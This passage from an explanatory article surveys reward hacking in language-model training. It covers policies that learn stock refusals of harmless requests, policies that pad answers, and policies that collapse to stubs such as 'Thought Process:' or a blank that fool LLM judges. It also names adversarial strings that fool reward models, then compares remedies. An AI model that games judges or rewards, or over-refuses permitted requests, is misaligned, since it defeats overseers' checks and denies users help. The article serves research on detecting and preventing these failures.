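Bai and colleagues think the policies had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, partly because refusing is easier to learn. A policy can score well on a harmful request just by recognising it and replying with something like "I can't answer that", whereas a helpful reply requires knowing the answer. During training, one policy's harmlessness scores reached the top of the range in the comparison data while its helpfulness scores were still ordinary.

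The data collection method made this worse. Each conversation continued from the response the crowdworker had chosen, so conversations about harmful requests became more harmful with every turn. After the first turn, the data contained no examples of an excellent reply, such as one that explains why the request is harmful and tries to talk the person out of it. The policy could learn from the comparisons what to avoid but not what to do instead, so the method unintentionally produced something close to a penalty-only reward.

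The KL penalty did little to prevent the refusals. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so it usually subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward. The researchers partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. The policy then trained more often on prompts where a refusal scores badly, though the score of any given response didn't change.

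Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately built a reward that favours refusing and measured the result. They trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. A program searched each response for phrases such as "I cannot" and gave it points according to the question's risk label:

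| Question | Refusing | Answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

The better response earns more points on both risky and harmless questions, but the policy doesn't see the label, so it can't tell for certain which kind of question it has. If a question has probability p of being risky and is otherwise harmless, refusing earns 4.5p − 1.5 points on average and answering earns 1.5 − 4.5p. Refusing therefore earns more whenever p is above about 33%. The reward also subtracts 0.01 points per word, so if an answer takes 150 words and a refusal takes 10, the threshold drops to about 18%.

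One training set had 415 harmless questions and 234 risky ones (36%). A policy that couldn't distinguish the two kinds would do best by refusing every question.

A stronger model then judged which responses were hacks. Most of its criteria concerned needless or stock refusals, but others covered generic and irrelevant answers. It classified 42.6% of the smallest model's responses as hacks and 18.3% of the largest model's. When ambiguous questions were added to training and testing, the smallest model's rate rose to 48.1%. Even for the largest model, the judge rated 54.9% of responses lower than those from before reinforcement learning.

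A second version of the reward gave credit for words shared with a reference answer and no longer favoured refusing ambiguous questions. With this version, the rates fell to 25.5% for the smallest model and 11.9% for the largest. Yao and colleagues changed several parts of the reward at once, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered most. Both rewards were programs, so these failures came from how the researchers set the points, not from a reward model's mistakes.

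### Judges that accept a stub

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found another cause when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with known answers. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each response with the reference answer and replied yes or no, for a reward of 1 or 0. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL divergence rose sharply.

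The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.26% of them with just "Thought Process:" and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

This run had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, but the penalty for a short opener is small. If the untrained model wrote the bare opener once in a million responses, the penalty for always writing it would be about 0.01 × log 1,000,000, or 0.14 points, leaving about 0.76 of the opener's 0.9 reward. Ignoring this run's reward rescaling, a policy would therefore score higher with the opener if the judge accepted fewer than roughly three-quarters of its real answers.

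To find out how common the weakness was, Zhao and colleagues tested other judges with ten replies that contain no answer. These were a single blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, three English openers, and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They used five sets of questions, including GSM8K, which has school arithmetic, and MATH, which has harder problems. The table shows how often judges accepted these replies as correct:

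| Judge | Blank space, GSM8K | Blank space, MATH | Average, all replies and sets | Highest single rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 92.4% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 29.0% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4% | 23.8% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 14.8% | 57.7% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 53.4% | 66.8% | 9.7% | 87.0% |
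| OpenAI o1 | 17.2% | 8.5% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

As a judge, Llama 3 70B accepted a blank space as a correct solution to more than nine in ten MATH problems. It and the other general-purpose judges had instructions to answer no if a solution was unclear or incomplete. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates for current models may differ.

General-Verifier, a model trained to check answers, accepted a blank space as the answer to 66.8% of MATH problems but a full stop for only 1.3%. In an earlier test by Huang and colleagues, it accepted 5.9% of single-character answers. A developer who tests a judge with punctuation alone could therefore miss its worst weakness.

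Larger judges weren't reliably better at rejecting stubs. Within the Qwen2.5 family, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters offered the best balance of accuracy and resistance to stubs, while those with 32 and 72 billion accepted more stubs. Zhao and colleagues suggest that large models solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. When they tested this by removing the question from the judge's prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, which supports the explanation. On a set of open-ended questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so something else must have led the judge to accept stubs there.

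Asking a judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

The researchers' repair was to add stubs to a judge's training data. They started from an existing set of 160,000 responses labelled right or wrong. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution, kept only its first sentence, and labelled it wrong. A typical example announces that the solver needs to find the mode, median and average of some donations. None of the ten test replies appeared in this data. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on all 180,000 examples:

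| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Average rate | Highest single rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning as a judge | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Fine-tuned on the original 160,000 examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Fine-tuned with the 20,000 stubs added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary judging examples, and the stubs removed most of the remaining errors. The repaired judge scored 0.90 for agreement with people, compared with 0.91 for the version without stubs, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. These results come from fixed replies, which are an easier test than a policy in training. For example, the Qwen process reward model resisted a search for token strings but still failed within 100 steps of training.

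### Collapse when the scorer is right

In the next three cases, the rewards came from programs that checked a final answer or ran tests. These cases show how training dynamics can make responses very short, but they are not evidence of reward-model error.

One of them involves length penalties, which developers use to make reasoning models cheaper to run. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics with several such penalties. One reward gave 1 point for a correct answer and subtracted 0.3 × ℓ/8,192, where ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens. On a test set of 500 problems, the results were:

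| Stage of training | Accuracy | Average tokens | Approximate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 88.8% | 5,553 | 0.68 |
| Step 400 | 86.8% | 3,279 | 0.75 |
| Step 1,200 | 68.0% | 561 | 0.66 |

The last column applies the reward formula to the other two columns, so it is only a rough guide to the rewards in training. It suggests that the final policy earned slightly less than the untrained one and much less than the policy at step 400. The shortest answers therefore didn't score best overall, and something other than the overall score must have kept pushing the policy towards them.

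Lee and colleagues attribute the pressure to shorten responses to their training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt at a hard problem is wrong, and half the attempts have 2,000 tokens and half have 2,100, the length penalty makes their rewards differ by less than 0.004. After the division, the shorter attempts get +1 and the longer ones −1, the same values as if the shorter ones had been right and the longer ones wrong. On a problem the policy never solves, the reward also consists only of the length penalty, so the response with the highest reward contains no reasoning at all.

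Dividing by the standard deviation keeps each of these normalised values below 4 in a group of 16, the size used in their paper, so the values can't grow without limit as the lengths become more alike, although the paper says they can. But the explanation doesn't need unlimited values, since a trivial difference in length already counts as much as the difference between right and wrong.

A bonus for short correct answers can also cause a collapse, even without a penalty on wrong answers. When Lee and colleagues tried this, one of two runs collapsed to 59.6% accuracy and 591 tokens. They also report that even a tiny length penalty on wrong answers caused collapse in further runs, but the formula they print for those runs favours longer wrong answers, so it is unclear what they tested.

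Training on problems that are too hard can reduce a model's accuracy even without a length penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training a model on one mathematics problem at a time. Easy and medium problems usually preserved or improved its accuracy on other problems. Some hard problems, which the model had failed in all eight attempts before training, also helped, but many sharply lowered accuracy, in some cases below that of the untrained model.

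The rewarded responses to harmful hard problems often lacked valid reasoning. For one geometry problem, the policy wrote only the number 40 in the required format. The program properly accepted 40 because it was the correct answer, but a policy can also get a correct number by guessing.

Suppose a policy guesses without reasoning in 1% of attempts and is right once in 50 guesses, while its attempts with reasoning succeed once in 10,000. In 10,000 attempts, it would produce about two correct guesses and one correct answer with reasoning. About two-thirds of the rewarded responses would contain no reasoning, and training would make such responses more common.

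*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports the shortest responses, from a coding agent with 14 billion parameters. The agent trained on about 280 tasks, each a real bug to fix in an existing software project, and received a reward of 1 if the project's tests passed and 0 otherwise. It rarely succeeded, and within 30 steps the policy's entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 and its outputs shrank to about four tokens.

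Verma attributes the collapse to the agent retreating to a short, safe output because it couldn't reach the reward. But four tokens that fix nothing earn 0, the same as a long failed attempt, so the reward didn't favour them. When every attempt in a group fails, all the normalised values are zero and the reward doesn't change the model. The shift to short outputs must have come from the few groups with a success or from some other part of the training method, and Verma doesn't establish which. The run had no KL penalty or entropy bonus to slow the collapse. This is a single run, so it shows that such a collapse can happen but not how often.

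### Why helpfulness rewards usually lengthen answers

When a response is scored on how offensive it is, an additional sentence can lose points but can't gain any. A helpfulness score usually encourages longer answers, because an additional fact can make an answer look more useful, and raters often don't notice when the fact is wrong. Bai and colleagues didn't expect their crowdworkers to check facts, and found that the workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work.

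Bai and colleagues' reward models learned a similar preference. In one test, the question was how US presidential elections work. The better response briefly admitted to not knowing, and the worse one was a detailed explanation with subtle errors. The reward models scored the detailed one much higher. An empty response would presumably score even lower than the admission, though Bai and colleagues didn't test one.

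The formula for Yao and colleagues' second reward shows the same effect. It gives 3 × √c points, where c is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response. Covering a quarter of those words earns 1.5 points, which offsets the length penalty for 150 words. A refusal contains few of the words in a useful answer, so it earns little from this term.

Policies trained for helpfulness pad their answers more often than they stop early. When a reward combines helpfulness and harmlessness, the same policy can give stock refusals to sensitive questions and pad its other answers.

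### Telling the causes apart

If a model starts giving very short responses, its developer can usually find the cause in two steps, using saved responses and their rewards.

1. Score the short responses on prompts that weren't used in training, and compare their rewards with those of the model's responses from before reinforcement learning. If the short responses don't score higher, the reward doesn't favour them, and the likely cause is the training method or a lack of useful examples.
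2. If they do score higher, have a careful person grade them by the scorer's own criterion, as with the empty response earlier, to see whether the criterion or the scorer is at fault.

The coding agent's four-token outputs would fail the first step because they pass no tests. The final policy trained with the length penalty would also fail it, by the rough calculation above. "Thought Process:" passes the first step if the earlier responses earned less than about 0.9, but no careful person would accept it as a correct answer, so the fault lies with the judge. Under the first reward from Yao and colleagues, refusing an ambiguous question passes both steps because the criterion itself gives more points for refusing.

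Using new prompts matters most when the training set is small. A policy trained on one geometry problem can earn full reward by writing "40", but the same response will rarely earn any reward on other problems.

Yao and colleagues propose a measure that automates part of this comparison. It is the share of the trained policy's responses that a stronger judge classifies as hacks, counting only prompts where the policy's reward is higher than the earlier model's. If that share is higher than the share over all prompts, the gains in reward are concentrated on bad responses. They found this for both their smallest and largest models with the first reward. The measure doesn't show whether the criterion is bad or the scorer made a mistake, so a person still has to read some of the responses.

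A fall in response length or entropy is a reason to run these checks, but it doesn't prove there is a problem. With a different reward design, Lee and colleagues cut their model's average response to 2,134 tokens while keeping accuracy at 88.4%. In one of Verma's other runs, a rule based on low entropy stopped training at around step 50, when the model scored 0.586 on held-out mathematics problems. After training resumed, its score rose to 0.653.

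## Which remedies work, and where does each fail?

The right remedy depends on the cause. More training data can correct a reward model that scores empty responses inaccurately, but it can't fix a criterion that ranks an empty response highest. Neither more data nor a better criterion is enough if training pushes the policy far beyond the responses that the reward model can score accurately.

### Completing an incomplete reward

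The cheapest repair is a short program that gives every empty response a fixed low score, such as −1. In the joke example, where the reward is 1 minus offence, suppose the policy can also reply with the single word "Sure", which bothers one reader in a thousand:

| Reply | Usefulness | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 1.000 | −1 |
| "Sure" | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
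| Bland joke | 0.5 | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| Good joke | 0.9 | 0.920 | 0.920 |

The one-word answer now scores highest. If the developer also requires at least five words, the refusal scores highest instead. The rule is worth having because it is exact and takes almost no effort to enforce, but it doesn't change the order of the remaining replies. Stahlberg and Byrne had the same problem when they ruled out very short translations.

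Adding a usefulness term re-ranks all the candidates at once. Among the earlier candidates, the good joke ranked first at any weight on offence between about 0.19 and 8. The remedy fails when the weight is outside the right range for a prompt, or when the usefulness score has its own errors, such as a bias towards longer responses.

OpenAI's rule-based rewards choose the weights by fitting them to a desired order of responses. For each pair in which response a should beat response b, Mu and colleagues minimise

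loss = max(0, 1 + R(b) − R(a))

where R is the total reward, including the score from the helpfulness model. If an ideal refusal scores 2.0 and a judgmental one 1.4, the loss is 0.4, and it reaches zero once the ideal refusal leads by a full point. There are only about 20 weights for each type of request, so the fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The researchers labelled 518 responses by hand to tune the grader's instructions. When they set the weights by hand instead, the policies generally refused more safe requests.

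They compared three policies, using human evaluators who didn't know which policy had written each response:

| Training data or reward | Responses without forbidden content | Safe requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so a policy that refused everything would score zero. The 5.4-point lead over human comparisons is well outside the margin of error, but the 1.3-point lead over helpfulness training alone could be due to chance. The policies saw each safety prompt only once during reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show whether longer training would expose weaknesses in the grader.

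The method needs an accurate grader. On the hand-labelled responses, the smallest model that Mu and colleagues tried judged 44% of statements correctly, and the largest 94%. Policies trained with smaller graders refused more safe requests. The method also works better for tasks where good responses are easy to specify. A developer can list the features of a good refusal much more easily than those of a good essay.

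Later work has extended the idea to such tasks through rubrics written for each prompt and checklists derived from each instruction. Wang and colleagues describe these methods, which developers now use in healthcare, scientific reasoning and long research tasks. A rubric that requires specific content gives an empty response almost no reward, but one that lists only prohibitions is still a penalty-only reward, however detailed it is. Any quality the rubric leaves out is also an omitted attribute in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sense, so a policy can sacrifice it to satisfy the listed items.

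### Showing the scorer what bad text looks like

Before training the human-data policy in the table, Mu and colleagues trained another that had a perfect safety score but refused every safe request in their evaluation. The annotators had followed the right criterion but produced too few examples of bad refusals. Only a third of the safe requests came with a refusal marked as bad, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The resulting reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers, although the safety comparisons made up only about 1% of its training data.

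For each safe request in the data, the researchers then replaced one of the worse responses with a refusal from a list of about 50. The next policy answered most safe requests but still refused about 15%.

The same remedy worked for MetricX, using blanks, and for the mathematics judge, using one-sentence stubs. These examples take little work to add because nobody needs to label them individually. But they cover only faults that someone anticipated. For example, the MetricX version that ranked every blank last often overlooked a missing ending.

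### Searching for the examples

A search can find faults that nobody thought of. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a second policy to attack the reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models and gives the attacking policy a reward of

R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y)

where R₁ is the score from the model under attack, R₂ is the score from the other, and λ is about 10. The attacker gets this reward only if R₁ is above the average for ordinary responses to the prompt. Suppose the first model gives an empty response 2.6, which is above that average. If the second gives it −3, the attacker earns 2.6 + 30 = 32.6. If both give it 2.6, the attacker earns 2.6 − 26 = −23.4 and learns to avoid it. The search therefore finds responses that one model overrates and the other marks down.

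Bukharin and colleagues attacked three of the top performers on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. They counted an attack as successful if the reward model preferred the attacking response to an ordinary one and people preferred the ordinary one:

| Reward model | Success rate, judged by people | Text that scored well |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | The prompt repeated |
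| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | Gibberish inside a long answer |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | Text without punctuation |

Ordinary overoptimisation produced successful attacks in only 18% to 24% of cases. For the second model, a language-model judge detected far fewer of the successful attacks than people did, which suggests that the attacks also worked on the judge.

To repair a reward model, the researchers added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each with an ordinary response as the winner and an attack as the loser. They then retrained the model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attacks stopped working. Policies trained against the repaired model kept improving on the original policy for two to three times as many steps as those trained against a standard one. In a simulated test with a gold reward, their peak quality rose only slightly, so the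 main benefit is that policies can be trained safely for longer.

The method misses mistakes that both reward models share, as the second calculation above shows. It also takes about three times as much computing as ordinary training. Adding more than 1,000 examples made the policies worse, possibly because the attacks resemble one another and the reward model overfits to them.

### Averaging several reward models

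An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the scores, usually by averaging them. If one model overrates a response by chance, lower scores from the others reduce the combined score.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models. When a single reward model picked the best of several summaries, a larger reward model rated its picks above the original policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a starting model and 90% for one whose members had different starting models. The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller ones, so it may share some of their errors, but the ensembles also did better under a separate language-model judge.

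Reinforcement learning exposed errors that all the reward models in the ensemble shared. About 8% of responses in the helpfulness data were lists, and preferred responses were no more likely to be lists than rejected ones. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Training for summary quality doubled the length of the summaries.

Another reward measured whether the source text supported a summary. Policies trained on it wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, whether the reward came from one model or from five. A summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to include a false one, so even an accurate reward model can favour short summaries. Averaging several models doesn't solve this, because it can't account for a quality that none of them measures.

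*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that as an ensemble grows, the policy's true reward approaches what it would be if training had used the average of all such reward models, including any bias they share. For example, suppose the models' shared error has a standard deviation of 1 and each model's own error has a standard deviation of 1.73, which gives a total standard deviation of 2. Averaging five models reduces the total to 1.26, and averaging 100 reduces it only to 1.01.

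Some ensembles also subtract a penalty when their members disagree. Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement predicted low quality well in strange text, where its correlation with quality was −0.70. Among ordinary responses the correlation was only −0.05, so the penalty would mostly add noise there.

### Filtering out irrelevant features

Making a reward model discard some information can also make it less likely to rely on length or stock phrases. *InfoRM*, by Miao, Zhang and colleagues, adds a bottleneck to the network. One part turns each response into a short list of numbers with random noise, and a second part computes the score from that list. Training minimises the usual comparison loss plus a penalty for each response, which grows as its list moves away from a fixed, uninformative distribution. Keeping a feature increases this penalty, so training pushes the model to drop any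 feature that doesn't help it predict preferences.

In a simulation with a gold reward and 25% of the labels deliberately wrong, the gold score fell late in training with a standard reward model but kept rising with InfoRM. A later version, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, tested InfoRM on four language models with GPT-4 as the judge. On helpfulness prompts, policies trained with InfoRM beat those trained with a standard reward model and a KL penalty in 62% to 71% of comparisons and lost at most 15%.

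The results on harmlessness prompts were much weaker. The table shows how often InfoRM's policies won and lost against the same opponent, first without any limit on how far they could move and then with an added penalty on unusual responses:

| Language model | InfoRM alone: won / lost | With added penalty: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.9% / 28.4% | 42.8% / 16.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.6% / 32.9% | 45.2% / 20.2% |
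| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.7% / 37.8% | 33.9% / 27.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.1% / 27.3% | 42.1% / 18.8% |

Two of the four policies trained with InfoRM alone lost more often than they won, and some declined late in training. These results come from prompts where a stock refusal can score well. A bottleneck may not help much with refusals because they predict preferences in safety data. If apologetic responses won 80% of the comparisons, a feature that detects apologies predicts preferences well enough that the bottleneck should keep it.

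The added penalty uses the bottleneck's list of numbers to measure how far a response lies from the original policy's responses, relative to the usual spread of those responses. The same distance is also used to detect hacking. The researchers flag any response so distant that fewer than 1% of the original policy's responses would be expected to lie as far out, so about 1% of responses should be flagged before training. In their runs, the flagged share stayed low at first and rose sharply as hacking appeared.

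GPT-4 identified the hacked responses for this test from a list of known patterns, including excessive caution and repetition, so the evidence is strongest for those patterns. The signal also depends on hacked responses being unusual, so more refusals may not stand out if the original policy already refuses often.

### Updating the reward model during training

A reward model trained once on old responses becomes less reliable as the policy changes. Collecting fresh human comparisons solved this in the Pong experiments, but doing so throughout a large training run is expensive. Huang and colleagues propose a cheaper method, R2M, which feeds the policy's internal state to the reward model and updates a small part of the reward model after every training step.

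With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, R2M raised the length-corrected win rate on the chatbot benchmark AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. When the researchers replaced the policy's internal state with random noise, the win rate was 25.4%, which suggests that the internal state contains useful information.

But the updates include no new human judgements. For each prompt, R2M takes the policy's responses that the reward model itself scores highest and lowest, and treats the highest as the winner. If the reward model already overrates apologies, an apologetic response will often win, and the update can strengthen the error. Held-out accuracy rose, which suggests that this strengthening of errors didn't dominate in these runs. The runs don't show what would happen if the policy found an exploit that the reward model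 scored above every honest answer, since the updates would then treat that exploit as the winner.

### Stopping sooner

A KL penalty during training and early stopping both limit how far the policy is optimised. This gives the policy less opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors but does not correct them.

Stopping at exactly the right moment is usually unnecessary, because the curves that Gao and colleagues measured are fairly flat near their peak. Suppose a developer saves a copy of the policy each time its KL divergence from the original quadruples, and people later choose the best copy. On the example curve with a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, if the copies span the peak, at least one will have at least 94% of the best possible gain.

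The proxy reward keeps rising after quality peaks, so the developer needs another measure to decide when to stop. This could be human ratings, a second reward model with different errors, or InfoRM's share of unusual responses. The best stopping point can also differ between kinds of prompt, as it did for helpfulness and harmlessness in the InfoRM runs. If the reward is badly incomplete, training may not help even at first. In the joke example, a policy rewarded only for inoffensiveness becomes less useful from the first update.

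A developer can also leave the policy's weights unchanged and use the reward model only to choose among n samples. This limits rare faults, because no response can become more than n times as probable. If the original policy gives an empty response once in 1,000 attempts and the reward model scores it highest, choosing among 16 samples will return an empty response about 1.6% of the time. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty could raise that rate to nearly 100%.

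The limit helps much less when the fault is common. In the joke example, the empty response and the refusal have a combined probability of 5%. They are also the two top-scoring replies under the penalty-only reward, so picking the highest-scoring of 16 samples returns one of them 56% of the time.

Selecting among a model's samples shifts its outputs only a limited amount, but gains a lot of reward for that shift. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* compared the score gained by several methods with the highest gain possible at each KL divergence. On a safety task and a summarisation task, best-of-n sampling came close to the maximum, while the three training methods fell well short. These gains were in the reward model's own score, so they don't show that selection produces better answers. Selection also takes a lot of compute, since every answer requires n samples, and approaching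 the maximum at the largest divergences took almost 10,000 samples per answer.

### Using a program instead

Some developers avoid learned rewards where they can. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of its reasoning model R1, with programs that checked final answers, ran code against tests and enforced a format. The 2025 paper *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a neural reward model may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining one takes extra resources and complicates the process.

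A program that compares a number with an answer key can't be fooled by confident prose or a single bracket. Its usual mistake is to reject correct answers, and the rule-based mathematics verifiers discussed earlier rejected about 14% of them. Each such mistake trains the policy to avoid a correct answer because of its notation. A learned verifier can accept many of these answers, but it brings back the risk of hacking. That risk seems smaller with verifiers that give only a verdict.

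Programs can also have incomplete criteria, like the sorting tests that accepted an empty list. Wang and colleagues point out that checking only the final answer ignores how the policy reached it, so a guess or a fabricated argument gets the same reward as a sound derivation. Scoring each step would address this, but the scorer is then usually a learned model again, and one such model gave full marks to a policy that only ever said it would solve the problem.

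The larger limitation is that no program can check whether a joke is funny or a condolence letter is kind. DeepSeek used learned reward models for general tasks when it trained R1.

### Is a more accurate reward model enough?

More accurate reward models often train better policies. Gao and colleagues got higher gold scores from larger reward models, and R2M improved both accuracy and win rates. But benchmark accuracy has been a poor guide to how well a reward model resists hacking. The models Bukharin and colleagues attacked successfully were among the best on RewardBench, and the optimised gibberish described earlier received high rewards from the top model on that benchmark's successor.

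Repairs that make hacking less likely can leave accuracy almost unchanged. Adv-RM's repaired reward model scored 83.99 on RewardBench, compared with 83.29 for the standard one, yet training against the repaired model stayed productive at least twice as long. InfoRM's accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of a standard reward model's in seven of eight tests on comparisons like those in its training data. Its advantage was larger on benchmarks with unfamiliar text, including 1.2 to 3.8 points on RewardBench, so a benchmark is more informative if it differs from the training data.

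*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* argues that even a perfect fit to comparisons doesn't limit how far the learned reward can be from the true one. The harmful part is the error on responses that the comparisons don't cover. The paper suggests also collecting judgements of how much better one response is than another, but these would leave the same gap unless they also covered unusual responses.

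The same work offers a more useful test than a benchmark. A developer samples responses from the original policy and has people or a trusted scorer rate them. The developer then averages the ratings, weighting each response by exp(r/β), where r is its score from the reward model under test. The result estimates how good the responses would be after ideal training with a KL penalty of strength β.

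In the joke example, usefulness averages 0.68 before training. The test predicts that training with the reward for inoffensiveness would lower this average to 0.62 at β = 0.1 and 0.24 at β = 0.01, so the developer could find the problem without training anything. In the paper's experiments, estimates of the reward model's own gain usually settled with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt, though small values of β needed more.

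This test can't detect a fault that never appears in the sample. A developer would also need to score blanks, one-word answers and stock refusals directly, and run a search like Adv-RM's for faults too rare or strange to turn up otherwise. Mu and colleagues' first human-data reward model scored refusals of safe requests almost as highly as helpful answers. They could have found this fault by scoring such refusals directly before using the model in training.

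The remedies compare as follows:

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed low score for blanks | Incomplete reward | Always puts blanks last | One-word answers and stock refusals |
| Usefulness term | Incomplete reward | Good joke leads at weights from 0.19 to 8 | One weight for all prompts; errors in the usefulness score |
| Rule-based rewards | Incomplete reward, badly chosen weights | F1 of 97.1, against 91.7 with human comparisons | Qualities not on the list; weak graders; subjective tasks |
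| Degenerate training examples | Errors on known kinds of bad text | MetricX ranks 94–97% of blanks correctly, up from 51–54% | Kinds of bad text that nobody added |
| Training on optimised attacks | Errors on unfamiliar text | Policies improve for 2–3 times as many steps | Errors that both reward models share; three times the computing |
| Ensembles | Errors of individual reward models | Win rate of 90%, against 85.3% for one model | Shared errors and missing criteria |
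| Information bottleneck | Reliance on irrelevant features | Wins 62–71% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts | Misleading features that predict preferences; harmlessness prompts |
| Updating the reward model | Changes in the policy's responses | Win rate rises from 28.4% to 34.5% | No new human labels |
| Early stopping | Too much optimisation | Gold scores peak and then fall | Needs a separate measure of quality |
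| Fewer samples to choose from | Too much optimisation | With 16 samples, a 0.1% fault stays below 2% | Faults that are already common |
| Programmed checks | Errors of learned scorers | Precision above 99% in mathematics | About 14% of correct answers rejected; tasks no program can check |
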